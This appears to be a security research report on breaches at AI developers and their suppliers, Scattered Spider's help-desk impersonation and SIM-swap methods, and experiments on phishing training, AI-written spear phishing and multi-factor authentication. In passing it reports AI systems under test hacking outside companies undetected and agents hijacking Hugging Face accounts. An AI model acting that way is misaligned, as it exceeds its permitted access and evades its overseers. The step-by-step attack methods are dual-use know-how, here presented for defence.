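An employee who steals information can use their own login, so the activity in the company's systems may look much the same as it would after a credential theft. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee arrested in 2024 on charges of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology for China. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. No court has ruled on those charges. The Indian Express covers both cases.

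Criminal cases can make public details that companies would not normally publish. The filing against the engineer, for example, indicates that an employee could use the AI tool to search for information about senior colleagues' travel and meetings. An intruder with a stolen employee login might be able to do the same.

Authorised tests have also reached AI developers' internal systems. In July 2026, the security firm Hacktron got into some of OpenAI's systems through employees' ChatGPT accounts. In October, the security startup Cathedral entered Anthropic's systems under the company's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find security flaws. Cathedral used weaknesses in other companies' business software to reach Slack messages, salary information and meeting transcripts, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Anthropic said that Cathedral did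 not access source code or weights, that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity, and that it cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

Cathedral, like the 2023 intruder at OpenAI, reached internal conversations but not model weights. This is consistent with office applications being easier to enter than weight storage, but two cases are too few to establish that.

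### The cases compared

The table covers the incidents in which an outsider tried to get into an AI company or one of its suppliers without permission. Disclosure times run from when the company or supplier noticed the incident, unless the table gives another starting point.

| Case | Way in | Credential involved | Furthest asset reached | Time until public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Not disclosed | Unknown | Design details in staff discussions | About 15 months after executives told staff, through the press |
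| OpenAI (SweetSpecter), 2024 | Emails carrying malware | None, according to OpenAI | None, according to OpenAI | Some months after the attempt |
| Mixpanel, 2025 | Phishing text message | Not stated | Names, email addresses and account identifiers of OpenAI customers | 17 or 18 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Contractor's access and a guessed address | Contractor's login | Use of the model | 14 days after first access, through the press |
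| Hugging Face, 2026 | Malicious dataset | Cloud and cluster credentials, taken after entry | Internal datasets and service credentials | Less than a week |
| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Stolen internal credentials, then a breach at a cloud provider | Internal credentials and customers' secrets | Customers' datasets and unfinished model weights | 3 days for the first intrusion, 16 for the second |

Credentials provided the way in at Fireworks and, if Bloomberg's account is correct, in the Mythos case. At Hugging Face they helped the attacker move further. Mixpanel may be another example, because phishing often aims to obtain a login, but the company's published explanation does not make this clear.

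The time until disclosure also depends on what the attacker took. OpenAI disclosed the loss of customers' email addresses within three weeks, but never announced the 2023 theft of its own design details. Its executives decided that the breach did not need to be public because customers and partners had lost nothing. If other companies reason the same way, published reports will cover customer data fairly well and thefts of research poorly.

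### Intrusions missing from the record

A company cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. In July 2026, Anthropic said that AI systems it was testing had hacked into three outside companies earlier that year without being detected, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026). If Anthropic had not found and disclosed these intrusions, they might never have appeared in any list of incidents.

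Even a careful first report can miss earlier activity. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack within days, but in September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had been hijacking Hugging Face user accounts and looking for weaknesses in the site as early as May. CNA's *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) attributes this to researchers who reviewed the activity. Based on the July notice alone, the intrusion would appear to have lasted a few days, but the relevant activity had begun about two months earlier.

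The estimated damage can also grow. When Fireworks notified its partners on 2 November, the developers involved thought the incident had exposed only synthetic test data. Four days later Fireworks warned Notion that the attackers might have taken real customer records, and by 8 November the companies had confirmed which records were taken. Early press reports of a breach are therefore a poor guide to its extent.

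Public cases cannot give a success rate for these attacks, because the total number of attempts is unknown. OpenAI disclosed the SweetSpecter phishing campaign, but companies block large numbers of phishing emails without announcing them. Public reports also do not allow a fair comparison between companies, because a developer with many published incidents may have weaker security, attract more attackers, or detect and disclose more incidents.

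### The record on stolen model weights

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The Fireworks breach is the closest case to one since then. Several reports, including Seyfferth's *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (2026) and those from Инк and 杨, say that the affected data included model weights. They all appear to rely on what Fireworks itself announced, so their agreement adds little confirmation.

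It is unclear whether the attackers stole the weights. According to 杨's summary, Fireworks's notice lists data that they accessed, but they may not have copied it out of the network. The weights were unfinished and belonged to a few customers. Fireworks specialises in running and adapting openly available models, so these may have been customised versions of models that anyone can download. If so, their theft could hurt the customers without giving the attackers a capability they could not get elsewhere.

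The breach still matters for the security of leading developers. A criminal group apparently looking for access it could resell reached stored weights through research machines hosted by another company. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably protect their most valuable models better than Fireworks protected its customers' unfinished ones, but they also use outside cloud providers, and their researchers need working access to checkpoints.

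As of early December 2026, no leading developer is publicly known to have lost its own weights to an outside intruder. How reassuring this is depends on how likely such a theft would be to become public. If each theft independently has a probability *q* of becoming known, the chance that *n* thefts all stay secret is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If half of thefts became public, five thefts would all stay secret only about 3% of the time, so the absence of known cases would be good evidence that there had not been many. If one in ten became public, all five would stay secret about 59% of the time, and the absence of known cases would be weak evidence.

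The true value of *q* is unknown and probably differs between attackers. People notice a leaked model when copies circulate on the internet, and criminals who demanded a ransom would have to tell the developer what they had taken. A government that wanted a model for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and its agencies would be better than most criminals at avoiding detection.

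Some evidence suggests that a state-backed attacker could succeed. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 of RAND's five security levels, which is not meant to withstand state-backed operations. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) summarises the findings. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said neither fully meets level 3. In an August risk report, Anthropic had acknowledged that its defences were insufficient against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques and against sophisticated insiders, and said that no leading developer had reached the level required.

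## Help-desk and account-recovery fraud in the Scattered Spider cases

Scattered Spider is the kind of criminal group that RAND's level 3 is meant to withstand. It specialises in entering large companies with real employees' logins. Its members often get a login by phoning the company's IT help desk, posing as a locked-out employee, and asking for a reset. This is fraud against account recovery, the procedure for regaining an account after losing a password or second factor.

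### Who Scattered Spider are

The most detailed official description is *Scattered Spider*, a joint advisory from FBI and CISA (2025) and partner agencies in Canada, Australia and the UK. CISA is the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The agencies published the advisory in November 2023 and revised it in July 2025, drawing on FBI investigations up to June 2025. They describe criminals who target large companies and the outside firms that run their help desks, then steal data and demand payment. Security companies track them under other names, including Octo Tempest, UNC3944 and Muddled Libra.

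British prosecutors told a court in July 2026 that a cybersecurity firm had coined the name "Scattered Spider", which described a pattern of behaviour more than a defined group, according to Geo News' *'Scattered Spider' hackers jailed for London transport cyberattack* (2026). The UK's National Crime Agency nevertheless calls the two defendants in that case leading members. ReadWrite's *Scattered Spider hackers sentenced after hack linked to MGM* describes Scattered Spider as a loose network of mostly English-speaking hackers who meet in an online scene known as "The Com".

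This disagreement affects how much readers can rely on the attributions. If investigators blame Scattered Spider for an intrusion because it began with a persuasive phone call, that intrusion is not independent evidence that the group uses such calls. Arresting members may also not end the method, since anyone can copy it.

The advisory combines many intrusions into one account. It doesn't name victims or give the share of calls that fail, and some of its content comes from press reports and unnamed "trusted third parties". Like RAND's real-world examples, it is good evidence of which techniques attackers use but not of how often those techniques work.

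### The intrusion, step by step

The attackers first use business websites, social media and leaked databases to find employees whose accounts have elevated access, and to learn their roles and personal details. Sometimes they buy an employee's or contractor's password on a criminal marketplace.

The attackers then phone the help desk to learn what a caller must provide to have a password reset. In further calls to the help desk and to employees, they collect those details for the person they have chosen. They may ask for so little in each call that whoever answers has no reason to be suspicious.

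Once they have the details, an attacker calls the help desk posing as the employee and persuades an agent to reset the password, move the second factor to a device the attacker holds, or both. If the company uses single sign-on, this can give the attackers access to many services at once. They also register their own second factor and install commercial remote-access software, which many IT departments use legitimately. In earlier intrusions, they connected an identity provider they controlled to the victim's single sign-on so they could log in as any employee even after password changes. The FBI and CISA have not identified this as a current tactic.

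The 2025 revision added calls to help desks in which attackers pose as employees. The older text mainly described members posing as IT staff to get passwords and one-time codes from employees, or sending them repeated push approval requests. Training employees to distrust calls from "IT" helps against the older method, but much less when the attacker calls the help desk, because the employee whose account is targeted may not be on the call.

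Once inside, the attackers search shared documents for stored credentials and for instructions for connecting to the company's private network. They look for code repositories, source code and code-signing certificates, which prove that software comes from the company. They also use the cloud provider's inventory service to find machines they can move to. If a company keeps data in Snowflake, a cloud data service, they often run thousands of queries immediately to copy as much as possible in a short time. They read the defenders' messages, which makes the intrusion harder to detect and contain.

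### Phone-number hijacking

In a SIM swap, a criminal tricks a mobile carrier into moving someone's phone number to a SIM card the criminal controls. The criminal can then receive login codes sent to the victim by text message or phone call, according to the US Department of Justice's *British National Pleads Guilty to Hacking into Companies*.

SIM swapping is a form of account-recovery fraud that targets the phone company. Carriers must be able to move a number to a new SIM when a customer loses a phone, and the criminal pretends to be that customer. An employer that sends login codes to mobile numbers therefore depends on the carrier's help desk, even if its own is excellent.

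A SIM swap does not capture codes from an authenticator app or affect hardware keys. However, a help desk may text a code to the employee's mobile number, or call it, before agreeing to a reset. After a SIM swap, the attacker receives that text or call, so the check appears to confirm that the caller is the employee.

The best-documented SIM swaps linked to the group targeted individuals. Conspirators sent phishing text messages to employees of at least a dozen companies, used the stolen logins to copy company data, and searched that data for people who owned cryptocurrency. They then hijacked those people's phone numbers to get into their accounts. The data stolen from some companies also included intellectual property.

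### MGM Resorts, 2023

In September 2023, an attack on the casino company MGM Resorts disabled hotel room keys, slot machines and payment systems. Martin (2026), in *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme*, reports an estimated cost to MGM of $100 million. ReadWrite attributes the attack to Scattered Spider and says the same campaign hit Caesars Entertainment, another casino company.

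Martin does not explain how the attackers got into MGM. The FBI and CISA cite an article about the MGM attack among their sources for the group's impersonation methods. The citation is consistent with a fraudulent call but does not prove there was one. The case is better evidence of how much the group's intrusions can cost than of how they begin.

### Marks & Spencer, 2025

Hackers entered the systems of the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S) on 17 April 2025, and the company detected them two days later. The M&S chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had used "sophisticated impersonation" of a third-party user (Claims Journal, 2025). The attack stopped online sales for 46 days (Databarracks, *Anatomy of a Crisis*, 2026), and its estimated cost was up to £300 million in profit (Sellers, *Sophisticated impersonation behind £300 million cyber attack*).

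Muhammad Yahya Patel, an adviser at the security company Huntress, told Computer Weekly that the attackers phoned a third-party service desk, pretended to be an M&S employee and asked for a password reset. His account goes further than Norman's. Press reports have linked the call to a service desk run by Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), which says it found no sign of compromise in its own systems.

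Patel's account and TCS's statement could both be true. If a contractor's agent resets a client's password for an impostor, the impostor may harm the client without ever entering the contractor's network. An investigation that looked only for intruders in the contractor's systems would then find none.

### Clorox and Cognizant, 2023

In July 2025, the cleaning-products company Clorox sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, over an attack in August 2023. The claims below are allegations that no court had tested when these reports came out in the weeks around the filing.

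Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) describes three partial transcripts in Clorox's complaint against Cognizant. In one, the caller says he has no password and cannot connect, and the agent replies, "let me provide the password to you". Clorox alleges that agents reset passwords without checking who was calling, and it is claiming $380 million. According to Cyber Daily's *Clorox sues Cognizant over 2023 cyber incident* (2025), reports identified the caller as part of Scattered Spider.

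Cognizant denies responsibility. It says it reasonably performed the "narrow scope of help desk services" that Clorox hired it to provide, and it blames Clorox's "inept" security for the damage.

If Clorox's account is accurate, the company had suitable rules but Cognizant's help-desk agents didn't follow them. *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) notes that the agents were supposed to verify callers through an internal Clorox system called MyID and notify the relevant people after each reset. The notice might have exposed the fraud even after an agent made a mistake.

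The Reuters article in Insurance Journal gives an employee number and a manager's name as examples of what the help-desk agents could have asked for. Scattered Spider collects this kind of information before calling, so asking for it would probably have stopped a careless impostor but might not have stopped a prepared one.

### Arrests and sentences

US and British courts have sentenced at least seven people linked to the group, five of them in a single California case. In that case, Tyler Buchanan, a 24-year-old from Dundee, was sentenced to six years in prison on 17 November 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *British National Sentenced to 6 Years in Federal Prison* (2026). Noah Urban is serving ten years, Ahmed Elbadawy and Evans Osiebo each received 45 months, and Joel Evans received two years. The conspirators stole more than $11.6 million in virtual currency.

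Martin writes that prosecutors had also charged the five over the MGM attack. But Buchanan's plea agreement covers a conspiracy that ended in April 2023, five months before that attack, so his conviction probably does not establish who was responsible for it.

In July 2026, a London court sentenced Thalha Jubair, 20, and Owen Flowers, 18, to five and a half years each after they pleaded guilty to hacking Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, in 2024. The attack disabled 148 systems and cost TfL £29 million in losses and recovery, according to The Hacker News' *Two Scattered Spider Hackers Get 5.5 Years Each* (2026). Flowers also admitted conspiring to attack one US healthcare organisation and attempting to attack another. Police arrested him three days after the TfL intrusion ended, while he was still attacking the healthcare organisations.

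Jubair also faces charges in New Jersey. US prosecutors accuse him and others of 120 intrusions affecting 47 US organisations, whose owners paid at least $115 million in ransoms (Krebs, 2026, *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial*). Those accusations remain unproven. In the M&S investigation, police arrested four people in July 2025 (Ames and Bain, *Beyond the Breach*).

The verdicts are strong evidence for some of the group's methods but weaker evidence for help-desk fraud. The California case was about phishing texts and SIM swaps. ReadWrite reports that the TfL hackers used social engineering to obtain employees' credentials, but it doesn't specify a call to the help desk. The public evidence for help-desk fraud therefore comes mainly from the advisory, victims' statements and Clorox's unproven complaint.

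### Why a stronger login makes recovery more attractive

An attacker can take over an employee's account by defeating either the login or the recovery procedure. If the two attacks succeed independently with probabilities *p* and *r*, an attacker who tries both gets in with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*).

Suppose that *p*, the attacker's chance of getting in through the login, is 40%, and *r*, the chance of getting in through account recovery, is 20%. The overall chance is 52%. If the company then gives everyone hardware keys, which reduce *p* to 1%, the overall chance falls to about 21%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from recovery, and no further change to the login can bring the total below 20%.

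The real improvement may be smaller, because attackers adapt. An attacker who used to split their time between phishing and calling the help desk can now spend all of it on calls. If this raises *r* to 40%, the overall chance returns to about 41%.

Recovery is also hard to secure because it exists for people who cannot pass the normal checks. An employee who has lost her phone cannot use it to prove who she is, so the company has to accept something else, often weaker. Hardware keys add to these cases because people lose them, and a company cannot reset a lost key like a forgotten password.

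A fraudulent reset can also be more useful to an attacker than a stolen session token, which stops working after hours or weeks. An attacker who has registered their own second factor may be able to start new sessions until somebody removes it. But resetting the password may lock out the real employee, whose call to the help desk could expose the fraud.

### Checks on the caller

The FBI and CISA recommend phishing-resistant MFA for as many services as possible, training against fraudulent calls, and closer monitoring for suspicious logins. Their list of mitigations does not explain how a help-desk agent should verify a caller. Phishing-resistant MFA protects an account from help-desk fraud only if a caller cannot persuade the help desk to replace the key.

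Companies can check an account-recovery request in several ways. The costs and weaknesses in the table are inferred from how each check works, not measured.

| Check | Main cost | How an attacker might still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Calling back a number already in the company's records | Useless to someone who has lost the phone | A SIM swap, or an earlier request to change the recorded number |
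| Confirmation from the employee's manager | Delay when the manager is asleep or travelling | Posing as the manager, or taking over the manager's account |
| Video call with an identity document | Staff time, and a reliable photo on file for comparison | A forged document or synthetic video |
| Visit to an office with an identity document | Travel, especially for remote staff | An accomplice who looks like the employee, or a corrupt insider |
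| Waiting period, with notice to the employee | Lost working time | Calling while the employee is on holiday or asleep |
| Spare hardware key, registered in advance | A second key for each person and a safe place for it | Stealing the spare key |

Two checks help most when an attacker would need different abilities to defeat them. A call-back and a text-message code both depend on the same phone number, so one SIM swap defeats both. Adding an approval from the manager's logged-in account would require the attacker to deceive or compromise a second person.

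A waiting period before restoring access gives the real employee a chance to object, but it does not verify the caller. It therefore works only if notice of the request goes somewhere the attacker does not control. Companies can reduce the lost time by restoring access in stages, for example email at once and source code or the research cluster a day later.

TfL's response shows what checking everyone in person involves. After the 2024 attack, all 27,000 employees had to go to an office to have their passwords reset. If we assume that each visit took two hours, the total would be 54,000 hours, or about 30 years of one person's full-time work. (The £29 million figure covers TfL's whole loss, and the sources do not give a separate cost for the resets.)

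Rules also fail when the staff who apply them have reasons to make exceptions. A help desk's job is to get people back to work, and an agent who refuses a genuine executive may expect a complaint. An outsourced agent may never have met anyone at the client company. Software that blocks a reset until the checks are done would remove some of this pressure, because the agent could no longer skip the checks, but it would also leave some genuine employees locked out for longer.

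### Cloned voices

Software can now imitate a particular person's voice from recordings, but this is of limited use in an ordinary call to a large help desk, because the agents do not usually know what the caller should sound like. Clorox says its attackers got passwords without answering any questions, in which case they would not have needed to imitate anyone's voice.

Voice imitation does more damage to checks that rely on recognizing a person. A manager who would notice a stranger's voice on the phone might approve a request that sounds like it came from a colleague. An attacker could also call the help desk in the manager's voice and approve the reset. Video calls have a similar problem because software can also imitate faces.

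Imitating an employee's voice does not help an attacker answer a call to that employee's real phone, use a manager's hardware key or pass an in-person identity check at an office. Companies that expect cloned voices would therefore do better to check which phone a caller can be reached on or which device they hold, and to treat a familiar voice as no evidence of identity. The drawback is that small teams lose their quickest and most natural check, recognizing a colleague's voice.

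### What carries over to AI developers

The public accounts of the intrusions at OpenAI, Hugging Face and Fireworks AI, and of the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, do not mention a fraudulent call to a help desk. Such a call cannot be ruled out at OpenAI in 2023 or at Fireworks, because neither company has disclosed how the intruders first got in.

Attackers of this kind have already shown interest in the industry. Jubair was convicted in 2023 of hacking and blackmailing Nvidia, whose chips many AI developers use, as part of an earlier group called Lapsus$. Technology companies were also among the targets in the California case. But most of the known crimes were for money, and a thief who wants a quick payment may prefer customer data to a model that is hard to copy and sell.

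An attacker would probably find it easy to choose whom to impersonate, because AI researchers often put their names on papers that describe their work, and many give recorded talks that could be used to clone their voices. However, an AI developer with a few thousand employees can check callers more carefully than a retailer with tens of thousands. If 500 people had access to sensitive research systems and each needed one reset a year, handling each reset in a two-hour office visit would take 1,000 hours, or a little over half of one person's working year.

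Contractors complicate account recovery. M&S described an attacker impersonating a third-party user, and Clorox blames an outsourced help desk. An AI developer could require its own researchers to recover their accounts in person while a contractor with access to its systems resets passwords over the phone. The developer would have to impose its recovery rules on suppliers too, or limit what their accounts can access.

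There is less evidence that a reset account would lead attackers to model weights. The FBI and CISA describe attackers moving through documents, code repositories and cloud machines, all of which AI developers have, but do not mention weights. The attackers quickly copied large amounts of data from Snowflake, which suggests that they would try to copy weights if they controlled an account that could read them. A successful call gives them the permissions of the person they impersonate, so a developer that requires separate approval for access to weight storage would still have a barrier, provided the same help desk cannot grant that approval.

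## Experiments on phishing and multi-factor authentication

Attackers who target the login itself, rather than the help desk, usually phish an employee for a password and then for the second factor. Researchers have run trials inside large organisations to measure how many staff click a phishing link or enter a password, and have used login records at Google and Microsoft to measure how often a second factor then keeps the intruder out.

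### How codes and push approvals fail

In text-message authentication, the identity provider texts a code to the employee's phone and she types it into the login page. The code is not tied to the real page, so a fake one can collect it just as easily. An attacker can also get the code without tricking her, by taking over her phone number with a SIM swap.

An authenticator app removes the phone company from the process. The app computes the code *c* = *f*(*k*, *t*) from the current time *t* and a secret key *k* that it shares with the provider. The code changes every 30 to 60 seconds. But it doesn't depend on the page's address either, so an attacker can still use a code typed into a fake page if they act quickly.

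Push approvals fail differently, because the employee has nothing to type. An attacker who already has her password starts a login, and the provider sends a genuine request to her phone. She may approve it by mistake, or give in after repeated requests, which security specialists call push fatigue. If she had a 1% chance of accepting each request, independently, 50 requests would give the attacker a 39% chance of getting in. In practice her chance of accepting would vary between requests, since she might become suspicious and call the security team, or be half asleep when one arrives.

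Under the number-matching rule that NIST now applies, an employee has to copy a number from the login screen to approve a login request. If an attacker started the login, the number is on the attacker's screen, so the employee cannot approve the request without speaking to the attacker. The rule helps much less if the employee is looking at a fake login page, because the page can show the number.

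### Relay phishing, message by message

Codes expire, so an attacker has to use them almost as soon as the victim types them. In relay phishing, also called adversary-in-the-middle phishing, a fake site does this by passing messages between the victim and the real site.

1. The victim follows a link to the fake site, which shows a copy of her company's login page.
2. She types her username and password, and the fake site passes them to the real one.
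3. The real site accepts the password and asks for a second proof. The fake site shows her the same request.
4. She types in a code, or approves the request that the real site has just sent to her phone.
5. If she typed a code, the fake site passes it on before it expires.
6. The real site accepts the login and returns a session token to the computer that logged in, which is the attacker's.

The attacker now has a working session and no longer needs the victim, who may see only an error message or the company's genuine home page.

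A hardware key breaks this sequence at the fourth step because it holds a separate key pair for each site. At each login, the site sends a new random number *r*. The browser passes *r* and the address of the open page, *a*, to the hardware key, which signs both and returns the signature *s* = Sign(*r*, *a*).

The hardware key has no key pair for a fake page's address, so it has nothing to sign with. Even if it did produce a signature, the signature would contain the fake address and the real site would refuse the login. The attacker could not correct the address without the private key. This protection works even if the victim does not notice anything wrong with the page.

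An attacker can still get around a security key. The attacker might use a fake login page to persuade an employee to choose a weaker factor, if the company still accepts one, or to install software that gives the attacker control of her computer. A help desk might issue a replacement key to an impostor, and malware can copy the session token after a genuine login.

### Phishing training in two large organisations

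Most companies also try to teach staff to recognise phishing. UC San Diego Health, a large US hospital system, tested such training on 19,789 employees over eight months of 2023, sending each a simulated phishing email about once a month. It randomly assigned staff to five groups. Clicking a link took the control group to an error page and the other four groups to different kinds of training page. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed the results in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*.

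Training reduced the failure rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email made a much larger difference, with 1.8% of recipients clicking on a message about resetting their Outlook password and 30.8% on one about a change to the vacation policy. By the end of the eight months, 56% of staff had clicked at least once, up from about 10% after the first month.

The effect was small partly because people barely looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who left it unfinished, though they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues also found no link between how recently employees had taken the hospital's compulsory annual course and how often they clicked.

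*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) found in an earlier trial that training made employees more susceptible to phishing. Over 15 months from July 2019, a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 of them. It divided these employees into 12 groups to test every combination of three settings for warnings, two for training and two for feedback on reported emails.

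Staff assigned to training clicked 3,593 times, and staff without it clicked 3,087 times. Lain and colleagues suggest that the training page may have given people a false sense that the IT department was protecting them. They tested one voluntary training page, so the result does not show that all training backfires. A later trial, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found small improvements, but Ho and colleagues point out that trained staff did no better than staff who were only emailed a warning about the consequences of failing again.

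Lain and colleagues got better results by putting a short warning above suspicious emails. Clicks fell 64%, from 3,964 in the group without warnings to 1,427. A longer warning that explained what was wrong with the email worked no better. The company attached these warnings to its own test emails, so the trial does not show how often a mail filter would recognise a real attack and add one.

Over the trial's 15 months, 32% of staff clicked on a phishing email at least once, and 25% did something dangerous, such as typing a password or enabling code in an attachment. About 4% of all the emails led to a dangerous action.

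*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much larger benefit from training, a 52% fall in susceptibility within six to eight months at an organisation with more than 1,300 employees. The entire workforce took part, so the fall appears to be a change over time, not a difference between trained and untrained people. Less tempting emails in the later months could explain much of it, since click rates varied widely between emails at the hospital. The paper also reports that about 70% of those who fell for one email did not do so again. But 69% of those who clicked in the trial by Lain and colleagues did so only once, although the company had assigned half its participants to no training.

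### Emails written by AI

Language models have made it cheaper to write a different phishing email for each person. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool that searched the web for information about a target and used it to write an email. They recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offering a $5 gift card or donation. The participants thought they had signed up for targeted marketing emails.

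The researchers assigned the participants at random to four groups of about 25. The table compares the click rates with those from a later field experiment by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) at TU Braunschweig, a German university.

| Type of email | Heiding and colleagues, 101 volunteers | Czybik and colleagues, about 7,700 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 12% | 4.1% written by people, 3.7% by AI |
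| Personalised by AI without help | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by AI with human help | 56% | Not reported |
| Targeted email written by people | 54% | 24.2%, sent to only 100 people |

The first experiment is limited evidence that AI has caught up with human experts, although it is often summarised as showing this. With 25 people in a group, a click rate of 54% has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The human experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, offering a research collaboration, while the AI wrote one for each person using details of their work. The experiment therefore compared an AI that researched each target in detail with people who did very little research. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same 101 participants and rates, so the journal version adds no new trial.

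Czybik and colleagues had a much larger sample, and their subjects had not volunteered information about themselves. According to Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026), the tool started from the email addresses of 7,741 employees and searched for their jobs, activities and interests. The click rates in the table come from Phishing Tackle, a company that sells phishing training. Press reports of the effect of personalisation range from a factor of 2.4, in the headline from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute involved, to almost three. Both are roughly right, since the 10.0% click rate for personalised emails is 2.4 times the rate for generic emails written by people and 2.7 times the rate for generic ones written by AI.

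In this larger experiment, emails that people wrote for 100 recipients did more than twice as well as the automated ones. This matters for AI developers because an attacker who wants a model's weights may need to deceive only one of a few dozen researchers, and can write to each by hand. If each of ten researchers had a 24% chance of clicking, independently, the chance of at least one click would be about 94%. Automation probably raises the risk more for organisations that attackers would not previously have bothered to research.

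*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people to judge phishing emails instead of trying to deceive them, because testing the attacks on their intended targets would raise serious ethical problems. One group judged AI-written emails and another judged real phishing emails from an industry archive. However, people who know they are rating emails are probably more alert than people clearing an inbox.

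AI can also help defenders. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. But a large company receives many thousands of legitimate emails a day, so a false-alarm rate too low to show up among 18 could still block a lot of them.

### Google's and Microsoft's measurements

Once an attacker has the password, the outcome depends on the second factor. The two main field studies are now several years old. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examined attempts to hijack Google accounts in early 2018 in which Google had asked for extra proof because the login looked suspicious. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) covered workplace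 accounts on Microsoft's identity service between April and September 2022.

| Second factor | Google: phishing attempts stopped | Google: targeted attempts stopped | Microsoft: failures when attackers had the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | 96% (± 1) | 76% (± 6) | 1.66% |
| App code | 94% (± 7) | Too few cases | 0.99% |
| Push approval | 99% (± 1) | 90% (± 9) | 0.97% |
| Hardware key | 100% (± 28) | Two cases, both stopped | Not reported |

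The hardware key's perfect record at Google comes from very few attempts, so its margin of error is wide. The case for keys therefore depends more on how they work than on these numbers.

Push approvals did better than text messages in both of Google's columns. Doerfler and colleagues think this is because the push request showed the location and type of the device trying to log in, which could alert the owner, whereas a text message contained only a code. Text codes also stayed valid longer, sometimes for hours or days, and could reach a criminal who had taken over the phone number. Neither company counted repeated push requests separately, so the figures do not show how well push approvals withstand push fatigue.

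Google counted an attempt as stopped if the attacker gave a wrong answer, chose another kind of challenge or left. Phishers skipped 45% of the push challenges they met. The 99% of attempts counted as stopped therefore includes some that phishers abandoned because they had thousands of other accounts to try.

### Why 99% says little about a targeted researcher

In the Microsoft study, the estimated compromise rate was 0.0079% for accounts with MFA and 1.0071% for accounts without it, a 99.22% reduction in risk. The study's best-known claim, that more than 99.99% of accounts with MFA remained secure, is less useful because most accounts escape compromise in any five-month period. About 98.99% of accounts without MFA also remained secure.

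Meyer and colleagues did not assign MFA at random. An organisation that had turned it on may also have had better passwords and more watchful administrators, so MFA may not be the only reason its accounts were compromised less often. The researchers' count also began with accounts that Microsoft had reviewed because of suspicious activity. An intruder who logged in from a plausible place at a plausible hour might never have prompted a review.

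The study's third figure is closer to a researcher's situation. Among 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 that had MFA and that attackers had tried to enter with the leaked password. MFA stopped 98.56% of those attacks, which implies about 113 failures. Yet most people trying passwords from a large leak are presumably looking for any account they can get into, and they move on when an attempt fails.

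An average over so many attempts can hide a complete failure against a rare kind of attacker. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is targeted and MFA stops 99.9% of the rest. MFA would stop 99.88% of all attempts if it stopped 76% of the targeted ones, and would still stop 99.80% if it stopped none of them.

Google's figures for targeted attacks are therefore the more relevant evidence, although they come from only 453 challenges on 214 accounts. They are also rates per challenge, and some targeted attackers faced as many as 12 challenges before giving up. If text codes stopped 76% of attempts and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried three times would have a 56% chance of success. The true figure could be lower, since a victim who refuses once may keep refusing.

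Attackers have also had years to adapt. Meyer and colleagues noted that MFA use had grown by more than 400% between 2019 and 2022. Criminals could ignore accounts with a second factor when few had one, but as MFA spreads, tools for relaying codes, like those in the criminal service that RAND described, become more worthwhile. Text codes, app codes and push approvals could well perform worse in newer measurements.

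### Twilio and Cloudflare, 2022

In summer 2022, similar attacks hit, at about the same time, Twilio, which provides messaging services to other businesses, and Cloudflare, which provides network and security services. Attackers tricked Twilio employees into believing that they needed to change their passwords (ITPro, *Cloudflare scuppers Twilio-like cyber attack with hardware keys*). The attackers got into the company's systems, and SecureWorld (2022) reports that the attack affected Twilio's customer accounts.

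Cloudflare (2022) describes in detail a phishing attack on its own employees. On 20 July, at least 76 employees received text messages within a minute, on work and personal phones. The messages linked to a copy of the company's login page. The attackers had registered the page's address less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's system for spotting imitations of its brand to catch it. The page immediately sent whatever people typed to the attackers through the messaging app Telegram, then asked for a code from an authenticator app.

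Three Cloudflare employees entered their passwords on the fake login page. The attackers tried the passwords on the real page, and they were correct, but the attackers could not log in because Cloudflare also required a hardware key. The fake page was also set up to download remote-control software, but none of the three employees got that far.

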